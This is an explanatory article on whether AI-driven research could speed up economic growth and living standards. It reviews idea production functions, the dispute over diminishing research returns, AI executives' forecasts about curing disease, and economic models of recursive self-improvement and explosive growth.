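# AI-driven invention and living standards: whether growth could accelerate, and which promised benefits are realistic

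## Living standards, invention and two per cent growth

AI-driven invention is the use of artificial intelligence to do part of the work of research, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, proposing new materials or writing and testing code. Economists trace most of the long rise in living standards to invention, so if machines can do research, that rise might speed up. Some economists think it could speed up enormously. Others expect a gradual or small change, because turning a good idea into a better life takes much work that AI does not yet do.

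Living standards here mean what people can consume, plus how long and how healthily they live. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, corrected for inflation and divided by the population. It reflects what people can buy fairly well, but it is a poor guide to their health. GDP includes payments to doctors and drug companies but not the extra years that patients live, and a cheap pill that replaces a long hospital stay can lower it. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests on his blog Conversable Economist (2026) that better health from AI-based research could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on economic growth. GDP per person is also an average, so it can rise while many people's incomes stay the same.

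### The record since 1870

Two economists named Jones work on this subject, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Charles Jones of Stanford. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said that American income per person, after inflation, is now 18 to 20 times its 1870 level and that life expectancy at birth has risen by about 35 years. The rise in income averages just under 2% a year.

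*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) shows that US income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year since 1880. It fell below that trend in the Great Depression and rebounded around the Second World War, then returned to trend. Over the same years the country adopted electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet, and none of them visibly changed the long-run rate. Jones raises the pessimistic possibility that the great inventions kept growth from slowing, and that AI is simply the next of them.

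Most of the gain in living standards came from doing things in new ways. Benjamin Jones gives the example of travelling from Illinois to California, which took five or six dangerous months by covered wagon in the mid-nineteenth century and takes less than five hours by jet today. Building more wagons could not have made the trip that fast.

### Why economists credit ideas

A country can invest part of its output each year in more machines, but each additional machine adds less to output than the one before because there are only so many workers to run them. To keep income growing by the same percentage through investment alone, the country would have to save an ever larger share of its output, and eventually more than all of it.

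Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on growth, argued that ideas make sustained growth possible. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of a factory that makes 100 cars a day. To make 200, the owner can build a second factory with its own machines and workers, but both factories can use the same car design and the same invention of the assembly line. Doubling the people and machines therefore doubles output, and any improvement in the design increases it further. Economists call ideas "nonrival" because one person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to everyone else, whereas a lathe can't be in two workshops at once.

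Income per person therefore depends on how many ideas a society has in total, and so on how many people look for them. Charles Jones (2021) built a model of growth from little more than this premise in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Jones presents it as surprising that more researchers make ideas that raise everyone's income, whereas more car workers make cars that go only to particular buyers.

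Economists can't count ideas directly, so they infer technical progress from output. Their main measure is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery with the same ovens and staff bakes 10% more bread this year than last, its TFP has risen by 10%. But TFP growth includes anything that raises output apart from extra labour and capital, such as a better recipe, a repealed regulation or the closure of a badly run competitor.

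### An equation for new ideas

An idea production function links research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new ideas. A common version is

ΔA / A = δ × S / A^β

A is the stock of ideas, and economists usually use the level of TFP as a proxy for it. ΔA is what a year of research adds to that stock, so the left side is the growth rate of ideas. S is the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) sets how productive a researcher is to begin with, and the exponent β (beta) sets how much harder discovery becomes as the stock grows.

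Romer's original model sets β at zero. A fixed number of researchers then produces the same percentage growth for ever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. But the number of researchers has risen many times over, and growth has not increased. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed that β is greater than zero, which means that research has diminishing returns. Each further advance takes more effort than the last, so growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

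The best-known evidence for this comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of productivity in an industry divided by the number of researchers working there. They calculated the number of researchers as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. Wherever they looked, research effort was rising and research productivity was falling.

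Their leading example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The pace held for decades, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep it up as in the early 1970s. Spread over about 21 doublings, that means each one needed some 14% more researchers than the one before. Extra research achieved far less in farming. Yields of the main US crops grew about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, or roughly 1.8-fold in total, while the research effort behind them grew between 6 and 24 times, depending on the crop. A single figure for how hard ideas are to find therefore combines very different fields.

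The pattern probably extends beyond the United States. According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method abroad in a 2020 follow-up and got a similar result.

### The dispute over the finding

For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of about 42. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, used their own data and found that research productivity fell by a factor of 38. They accept that productivity growth per unit of research effort has dropped steeply, but they dispute the conclusion that researchers have become worse at finding ideas.

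Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an idea. In an example from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, US farm research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Measured in bushels, researchers were doing as well as ever, but percentage growth fell from 1.5% a year to 1.0% because the same 1.5 bushels were added to a higher yield. Bloom and colleagues define a constant flow of ideas as one that gives constant percentage growth, and they admit that they chose this definition for convenience. They wrote that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" Alston and Pardey say they would object much less to that title. Percentage growth is what matters for living standards, so on this point the substance of the finding holds even if the paper's title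 is inaccurate.

A more serious objection concerns timing. Bloom and colleagues compare this year's growth with this year's researchers, as if a discovery reached every farm at once and then stayed useful forever. Alston and Pardey note that the standard models of farm research run over 35 or 50 years, with a long wait before the peak effect and a decline afterwards. Pests adapt, the climate shifts, and newer seeds displace old ones, so much research only preserves earlier gains. In their models, researchers remain as able as before, but a constant research budget still ends in zero growth.

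The largest challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from output, whereas Fort and colleagues test two links separately, from research to patents and from patents to growth, using census records of US private employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose. In the late 1970s a firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.6% more patents; by the mid-2010s it got about 4.8% more. "Breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, also rose relative to spending. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth that firms had for reasons other than their own patents declined.

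The cause of the decline is still unsettled. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now gain less from one another's ideas, perhaps because big companies have become better at keeping rivals out. Asterisk goes further and attributes the decline to markets, citing work on the same census data in which less productive firms gained ground on more productive ones.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and their estimates do not show cause and effect. They also note that more patents per year need not mean faster growth in the stock of patents. As in the corn example, if every researcher keeps producing the same number of ideas, those ideas add a smaller and smaller percentage to the growing stock. So firms may be as inventive per dollar as they ever were, and steady 2% growth could still require more researchers every decade.

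Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the return a US manufacturing firm earns on an extra dollar of research and development has roughly doubled since the 1970s, which fits with both sides. They attribute this to new products making rivals' products obsolete faster. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet for personal computers, appeared in 1979, faced more than 18 competitors and soon lost its lead to Lotus, which released its program in 1983. When one product displaces another, some of the winner's gain is the loser's loss, so research can be very profitable for the firm that does it while adding much less to the economy as a whole.

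In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that research has had to draw on less talented people as its share of the US workforce has tripled since the 1960s. From earnings data, including the fact that people who leave research earn less than those who stay, they estimate that researchers' average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. This decline in ability should end once the research share stops growing. Allowing for that makes the long-run growth rate in their model 1.85 times higher, a gain of about half a percentage point a year. The correction is large, but a halving of ability accounts for only a factor of two in the roughly fortyfold decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured over a somewhat longer period.

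None of these critics denies that the country now puts far more effort into research for the same growth or less. They disagree about the cause, and the cause matters for AI. A large new supply of researchers is the obvious remedy if ideas are harder to find, but it will help less if firms find plenty of ideas that the economy fails to use.

### Doubling times, and where AI comes in

The equation also makes the 2% line look less secure than its long history suggests. If β is above zero, long-run growth equals the growth rate of the number of researchers divided by β. A society cannot keep raising the share of its people who do research, so in the end the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. If β is 3 and the population grows 1% a year, income per person grows by a third of 1% a year. Charles Jones (2023) told central bankers at Jackson Hole that rising education and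 rising investment in ideas had lifted American growth since the 1950s, that neither can rise for ever, and that falling population growth around the world adds to the case for a slowdown.

Doubling times are the easiest way to see how much a change in the growth rate would matter. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives roughly the number of years income takes to double. The last column shows how long each rate would take to produce a nineteenfold rise, the middle of the range for the United States since 1870.

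| Growth in income per person | Time to double | Time to repeat the rise since 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | about 150 years |
| 3.5% a year | 20 years | about 86 years |
| 10% a year | about 7 years | about 31 years |
| 30% a year | under 3 years | about 11 years |

Average income doubles about twice in a long lifetime if it grows 2% a year, and about four times if it grows 3.5% a year. At 30%, it would multiply by more between a child's birth and the start of secondary school than it has since 1870.

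So far S has meant people, whom a society has to raise and educate. An AI system that does a researcher's work can run in as many copies as there are computers for it, so population growth would no longer limit the number of researchers. Charles Jones thinks growth could stay at 2%, but he considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise the rate.

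## What AI companies promise on health, climate and poverty

AI companies have described what they think would happen if their systems took over much of the work of research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave an unusually detailed account in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before AI, and his central forecast is that AI could let biologists make 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years.

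That forecast period begins only when "powerful AI" exists, and Amodei assumes this will happen without making a case for it. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone for weeks on one task. It has no body, but it can order materials and direct experiments. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

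### The argument for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei asks what would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful, since an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them take time whoever designs them. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerator data can decide between. Chaotic systems stay hard to predict however clever the forecaster. Laws, habits and governments also hold back inventions that work, such as nuclear power. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over the years, for example by developing cell experiments that replace slower animal ones.

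Amodei thinks talent is the scarcer input in biology. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Amodei guesses that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often. He reasons that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began small and with little money, and most did not depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue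 hundreds at once.

He limits his estimate to tenfold because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and because researchers must repeat experiments and learn from each round. He is "very skeptical" that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year.

The argument is hard to check because it draws on successes, and nobody can list the tools that able people looked for in 1990 but that were not there to find. It also has to fit the fact that a huge increase in American research effort over the past century did not raise growth. Amodei might reply that most of the extra researchers were not the kind who invent gene editing, and Ekerdt and Wu's finding that researchers' average ability has fallen gives this some support. The finding does not establish the number ten, which Amodei himself presents as a guess.

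The obvious objection to Amodei's forecast is that clinical trials are slow. He blames much of this on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and measuring so small an effect takes a huge study. Treatments that work very well get through trials faster. He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks that about a year per drug is compatible with his forecast. But infections also accumulated unusually quickly in those trials, and governments were willing to pay in advance, so a drug for a slow disease would probably take longer.

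### What he expects medicine to achieve

Amodei's list includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness and cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. He says that he used no rigorous method and that the details will almost certainly be wrong.

Cancer death rates have fallen about 2% a year for several decades, and he infers that a century at this pace would eliminate most cancer. At 2% a year, death rates would fall about 64% in 50 years and about 87% in 100 years, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. His forecast therefore holds only if AI delivers more than a century of ordinary progress in a decade, or if the decline steepens.

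The boldest item on Amodei's list is doubling the human lifespan to about 150. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he calls another doubling "on trend". He grants that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, many in childhood, whereas the next would have to come from slowing ageing. He also accepts that people might achieve the doubling within his 5-to-10-year period without yet being able to know it.

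### Poverty and climate

Amodei is much less confident that AI can close income gaps between countries than that it can invent things. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. Economies are complicated, and new technology does not remove the corruption and weak institutions that keep countries poor.

He is most hopeful about health. Top-down campaigns have eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio, and AI could plan such campaigns better. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He suggests aiming for poor countries to be healthier by then than rich countries are today.

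On income, Amodei offers a "dream scenario" of 20% growth a year in the developing world. Half would come from governments making better economic decisions with advice from AI, and half from the spread of new technology. The precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. Amodei says the scenario would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so income would be close to China's level only at the end of that range. Population growth would lower the figure per person. Amodei says this will not happen by default, and he worries that automation could make it harder for countries without much industry to develop.

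Amodei covers climate in one paragraph, within his discussion of poverty. He expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal from the air and lab-grown meat, making emissions cuts cheap enough that many objections no longer apply. He gives no dates or quantities, and says technology is not the only obstacle.

### Hassabis and Altman on abundance

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In an interview TIME published in 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he looked ten or more years ahead to "potentially curing maybe all diseases", along with fusion power, better batteries and new superconductors. He went further the same year on the American television programme 60 Minutes, saying that AI could help end all disease within the next decade and could cut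 the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks, according to Analytics India Magazine. Design is only the first stage of making a medicine, so it could become that much faster without bringing the end of disease much closer. In February 2026 he was still forecasting "radical abundance", but Fortune (2026) reported that he expected a turbulent transition of about a decade first.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts more weight on growth in general. In an early 2025 blog post quoted by PC Gamer, he called the growth ahead "astonishing" and said people could now imagine curing all diseases. In June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He wrote that with those two and "good governance", people could in theory have anything else.

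Altman bases his predictions on feedback loops. AI would speed up AI research, perhaps until a decade's work takes a year or a month. Robots would run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots, and those robots would build more chip plants and data centres. The cost of intelligence would then fall towards the cost of the electricity that runs it. The next section covers formal growth models, which contain similar loops. Altman does not explain where the abundant energy will come from or how clinical trials will keep pace. For poor countries he offers only the general aim of making superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, cheap and widely available.

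### What changed in 2026

By 2026 Amodei was stressing that the benefits of AI depended on surviving its risks. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described his earlier vision as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with those risks, and said that powerful AI might be one or two years away. The following month, one of Anthropic's science leads described a more modest version of the compressed century to Fortune (2026), in which AI agents take over the slow analysis and coordination that delay laboratory work, while people still make the breakthroughs.

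Amodei made the clearest concession in July, when he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around research. Anthropic says on its website that the early stages of this compression of progress are visible, citing new mathematical proofs, data analyses that used to need a whole team, and links between genes found in data on millions of cells. AI can do all of this work on a computer, where Amodei's own theory predicts the fewest delays.

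Yet the forecast became firmer. In August Amodei wrote on X that "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years". CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* reported the remark alongside the company's plans to make money from medicine. In November, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past* quoted him. Anthropic used softer words in its prospectus, the formal document for investors. Turner's (2026) *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* quotes it as saying that AI will "profoundly accelerate" progress in medicine, "potentially curing" those diseases.

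Amodei's dates have hardly changed. In 2024 he said that, on an aggressive timeline, AI would deliver his medical list in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036. His current estimate of five to ten years, counted from August 2026, gives the same window. He first gave those dates for a fast case in which powerful AI arrived around 2026. He now gives them as what he expects, although in July he said that the tenfold rate had not begun. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such timelines "complete BS", according to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*.

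### Five conditions for a benefit to arrive

Amodei's list of things that can run short is a good start for judging these promises, because each item raises a question about a particular benefit. An AI-driven invention can improve people's lives only if five things are true.

1. AI can already do the needed work. If it must improve first, the promise depends on a forecast about AI as well as one about medicine or energy.
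2. A missing invention is the obstacle. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease survived until the 1970s, largely because the vaccine did not reach everyone who needed it.
3. Physical tests and construction can be quick. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, puts the time from a finished drug candidate to approval at about twelve years, The Decoder reported.
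4. Someone will pay for delivery, which covers everything between a working invention and its use, such as building, training and maintenance. Mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa because customers bought them. Many diseases have no such customers, and in 2026 Anthropic started its own drug programmes for some that large companies consider unprofitable.
5. Governments and users act. Amodei observes that people adopt most health and consumer technologies when the choice is their own, and that technologies such as nuclear power, which need a collective political decision, are the ones that stall.

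The evidence may show that a condition for a promised benefit holds, show that it fails, or leave the question open. Open questions make a promise speculative, and they can add up, as they do for a malaria vaccine. Amodei argues that a vaccine given only once would make malaria much easier to eradicate, because people can catch the disease repeatedly and need treatment each time.

If a company promises that AI will design a one-dose malaria vaccine, only the design has to succeed. If it promises an approved vaccine, the trials must also go quickly. If it promises that far fewer children will die of malaria, three more conditions must hold: the lack of a one-dose vaccine must be the real obstacle, donors or governments must buy the doses, and health workers and parents must use them. If each of the five conditions had, for illustration, an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of success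 would be 80% for the design, 64% for the approved vaccine and 33% for the fall in deaths.

In practice, the conditions are not independent. A vaccine that worked extremely well would pass its trials sooner and find funders more easily, so the true odds of the last promise would be somewhat better than multiplying the probabilities gives. But the odds improve most when a condition is known to be met. If a one-dose vaccine had already passed its trials, the first and third conditions would be met, and the chance of a fall in deaths would rise from 33% to 51% with the other three estimates unchanged.

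## The case that automated research leads to explosive growth

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

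Whether self-improvement leads to explosive growth depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose a company's AI researchers take a year to double the number of AI researchers its computers can run. The doubled team then tries to double itself again, but the easy improvements are gone, so the next doubling takes more work. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, it still takes a year, because the team is also twice as large, and growth is steady. If each takes four times as much work, the second doubling takes two years and the third four, and the growth rate falls toward zero. If each takes only one and a half times as much, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

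AI improves itself in all three cases, but only the accelerating case is explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. The cases differ in β, the exponent in the idea production function that sets how quickly discovery gets harder. It is 1 in the steady case, 2 in the fading case and about 0.6 in the accelerating one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same correction to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that progress could slow down even if machines did all of AI research.

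### Why machines close a loop that people leave open

When people do the research, new ideas make everyone richer, but that wealth does not keep increasing the number of researchers. It once did, because better farming and tools fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer looked at a million years of population history and found that the larger the population was, the faster it grew. This feedback loop broke when families in richer countries began to have fewer children.

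Computers could restore the feedback loop between wealth and ideas, because a richer society can build more of them and better ideas make each one do more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two such loops. In the technological loop, better software lets the same chips do more research, better chips run more AI researchers, and each advance speeds up work in the other fields. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips and more research. Two of the four economists have ties to the subject. Anton Korinek has a post at Anthropic as well as at the University of Virginia, and Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies very fast AI progress.

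Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already asked when automation makes growth explode, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In one of their cases, machines do a fixed share f of research and earn a share α of the income from ordinary production. Growth then explodes if

f / (β × (1 − α)) > 1

For the whole economy, Davidson and colleagues use a β of 3.1. If machines and buildings earn a third of income, the left side is only 0.48 even when machines do all the research (f = 1). So a loop of ordinary machines and inventions is too weak to produce explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues get a different answer because the machines in their model are computers, which improve much faster than most other things.

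### The condition, worked through

Davidson and colleagues state their condition for any number of research fields. They start from a table of how strongly progress in each field speeds up progress in every other, and growth explodes when the table's overall multiplier (its largest eigenvalue) exceeds 1. With a fixed number of human workers, no duplicated research, and machines keeping a constant share of the work, the condition reduces to a sum:

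f_software / β_software + f_chips / β_chips + 1.5 × f_other / β_other + f_goods > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that machines have taken over in one field: software research, chip research, all other research, or the production of goods and services. Each β is the strength of diminishing returns in that field. The 1.5 comes from the economic loop. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new machines, and those raise output again. If machines and buildings earn a third of income, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 1.5%.

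The sum measures how much extra AI labour an initial increase produces after one pass through the feedback loops. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. If machines do 20% of chip research, total chip research rises by 0.2%. Chips then improve until new ideas are 0.2% harder to find, which happens after a 1% gain if β is 0.2. Chips that are 1% better can run 1% more AI labour, which matches the initial increase. If the loops produce a larger increase than the initial one, growth accelerates.

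The β of 0.2 for chips fits Moore's law, in which each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the one before (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). For software, Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1, so each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the one before.

| Where machines take over tasks | Left side of the condition | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | more than 100% |
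| Chip research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6f | 17% |
| All research and production | about 7.5f | 13% |

These thresholds are low because of chips, which contribute 5 of the 6 units in the third row and two thirds of the total in the last. If chip progress were twice as hard as the historical record implies, with a β of 0.4, the threshold would be 40% for chip research alone and about 29% for software and chips together. For software alone, the left side is exactly 1 when every task is automated, so growth continues at a constant rate. A small error in β could mean that growth speeds up or slows down instead.

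Crossing a threshold also doesn't determine how fast growth accelerates. At 17%, the loops return barely more than went into them, so growth would pick up extremely slowly.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues estimated the timing with a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output heads to infinity within six years. So little automation is needed elsewhere because software contributes 1 to the total in the condition, chip research another 0.25, and the rest of the economy about 0.07. The sum is 1.32, above the threshold of 1. With software research fully automated, the total would stay above 1 even if software were much harder to improve than Davidson and colleagues assume, up to a β of about 1.5.

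The six-year forecast assumes that machines do every task in software research, which no company has yet achieved, and that the historical figures for diminishing returns still apply far outside the range in which they were measured.

The models' prediction of infinite growth deserves less weight than their prediction of acceleration. Ord (2026) studies the mathematics of such models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity to become infinite. The usual equations assume that each improvement immediately contributes to further improvement, but real improvements arrive in steps, as a company trains a model, uses it for research, and then trains the next one. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time for each step shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the gains per step. If each step took three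 months and made AI 50% better, AI would become about five times better every year for as long as improvement remained possible, without ever reaching infinity.

Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and new chips depend on factories that take years to build. Ord thinks growth will most likely start at today's pace, accelerate as machines take over the slow steps, and settle at a much higher rate before limits of data, hardware or intelligence itself cause a plateau. An economy on that path would still grow much faster than 2% a year for a time.

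Ord also points out that the models count how much AI labour a given set of chips can supply but leave out gains in how clever each AI is. In that respect, they may understate the acceleration.

### A century of progress in a decade

Faster AI research raises living standards only if AI then speeds up research in other fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably speed up that research enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They illustrate the speed by imagining the last century at ten times the pace, with the first non-stop flight across the Pacific in late 1925 and people walking on the Moon in mid-1929.

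Their argument rests on growth rates. The world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI's total capacity for mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, because three trends multiply together. Developers use about 4.5 times more computing power each year to train their largest models. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and improvements made after the main training add perhaps another factor of three. This hardly matters while AI does little research, but once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

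Diminishing returns alone do not defeat the argument. If TFP normally rises 1% a year, it multiplies by about 2.7 over a century. With a β of 3.1, ideas would then be about 22 times as hard to find. Fitting that century of progress into a decade would also take ten times the effort, because progress would be ten times as fast. Research effort would therefore have to reach about 220 times its present level by the end of the decade, growing roughly 70% a year. No human population could supply that much effort, but the growth rate is modest next to the trends that MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolate.

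The calculation works only if AI labour can replace all the inputs to research, including laboratory work. MacAskill and Moorhouse think progress would accelerate most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in fields where experiments are slow or costly, such as drug development. If a century of technological progress took ten years and income kept pace, income would grow by about 22% a year. People would benefit less if the slow fields were the ones they cared about most.

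### How firm the estimates of diminishing returns are

A feedback loop could run fastest in software, so most measurements come from there. Researchers usually report the return to research, r, which is roughly 1 divided by β and gives the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Once machines do all the work, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. The table gives estimates by Erdil and colleagues for chess programs, by Davidson and Houlden for computer vision (the first row for that field), and by Ho and Whitfill for computer vision and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares them with a new estimate for the cost of running trained models.

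| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Running trained models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central figures are above 1, but only the range for language models lies wholly above it. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that if the Ho and Whitfill figures held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If the true value were 0.8, progress would slow down instead.

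All these estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research and their computing power was growing quickly. If some of the progress credited to researchers came from running more experiments on more chips, these estimates of r are too high for a world where the supply of chips is fixed. Tadepalli lists measurements of how fast AI models become cheaper to run or train at a given level of performance. They range from 9% a year, for improvements that help models of any size, to more than threefold a year.

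### What counts as automated

The share f in the condition measures how much total research rises when AI labour rises by 1%, which can differ from the share of work AI does. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, and that by August AI was completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Both figures exceed the 17% threshold, but they don't show that f does, because the pace of research may depend on something else, such as choosing the right experiment or waiting for its results.

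Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget sensibly, the weight of each input in research matches its share of spending. The nearest real counterpart of f is therefore the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, rather than on salaries and experiments. They found no published data on this share. It can be small even when AI does work that used to take up many of a researcher's hours, because AI has made that work very cheap.

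Cunningham and colleagues asked how much each improvement in AI would have to speed up research for progress to sustain itself. They measured improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number, and found that each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Between early 2025 and the middle of 2026, Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate was too high. They conclude that AI progress did not sustain itself over that period, but that AI's contribution to its own progress is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

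### The answer to the bottleneck objection

The calculation of when growth becomes explosive assumes that machines keep the same weight in research however plentiful they become. Critics reply that essential tasks still done by people would slow the whole process, so a laboratory with a million AI programmers and one human experimenter would move at the experimenter's pace. If tasks cannot easily replace one another, automating 17% of them once would raise growth only temporarily.

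Davidson and colleagues accept the premise but argue that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation keeps spreading fast enough, because each new task that machines take over removes part of the obstacle. Chan and colleagues call this indirect evidence. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will slow the rest.

Tadepalli makes the reply testable by separating AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research a chip yields on those tasks. The usual models assume that enough weak researchers, such as first-year students, could do the work of the best scientist in the field. Tadepalli drops that assumption and finds that an explosion needs both kinds of progress. If only efficiency improves, AI labour piles up on tasks already automated while people struggle with the rest. If only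 capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

Recent progress in AI capability supports Davidson and colleagues. Tadepalli assumes that tasks replace one another poorly (an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, where any figure below 1 makes every task essential). On that assumption, the share of research that only people can do must shrink by about 28% a year. Tadepalli estimates the actual rate from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In these tests, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Slightly less than half of that gain comes from better software, the part that could continue with a fixed supply of chips. Together with data on how long research tasks take, this implies that the human-only share is falling by roughly 69% a year.

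Extrapolating from METR's 96 test tasks to real research is a big step, though. It requires assuming that a task's length measures its difficulty, so that a three-week project is harder than a three-hour one but not different in kind, and that the pattern continues for tasks longer than any in the tests.

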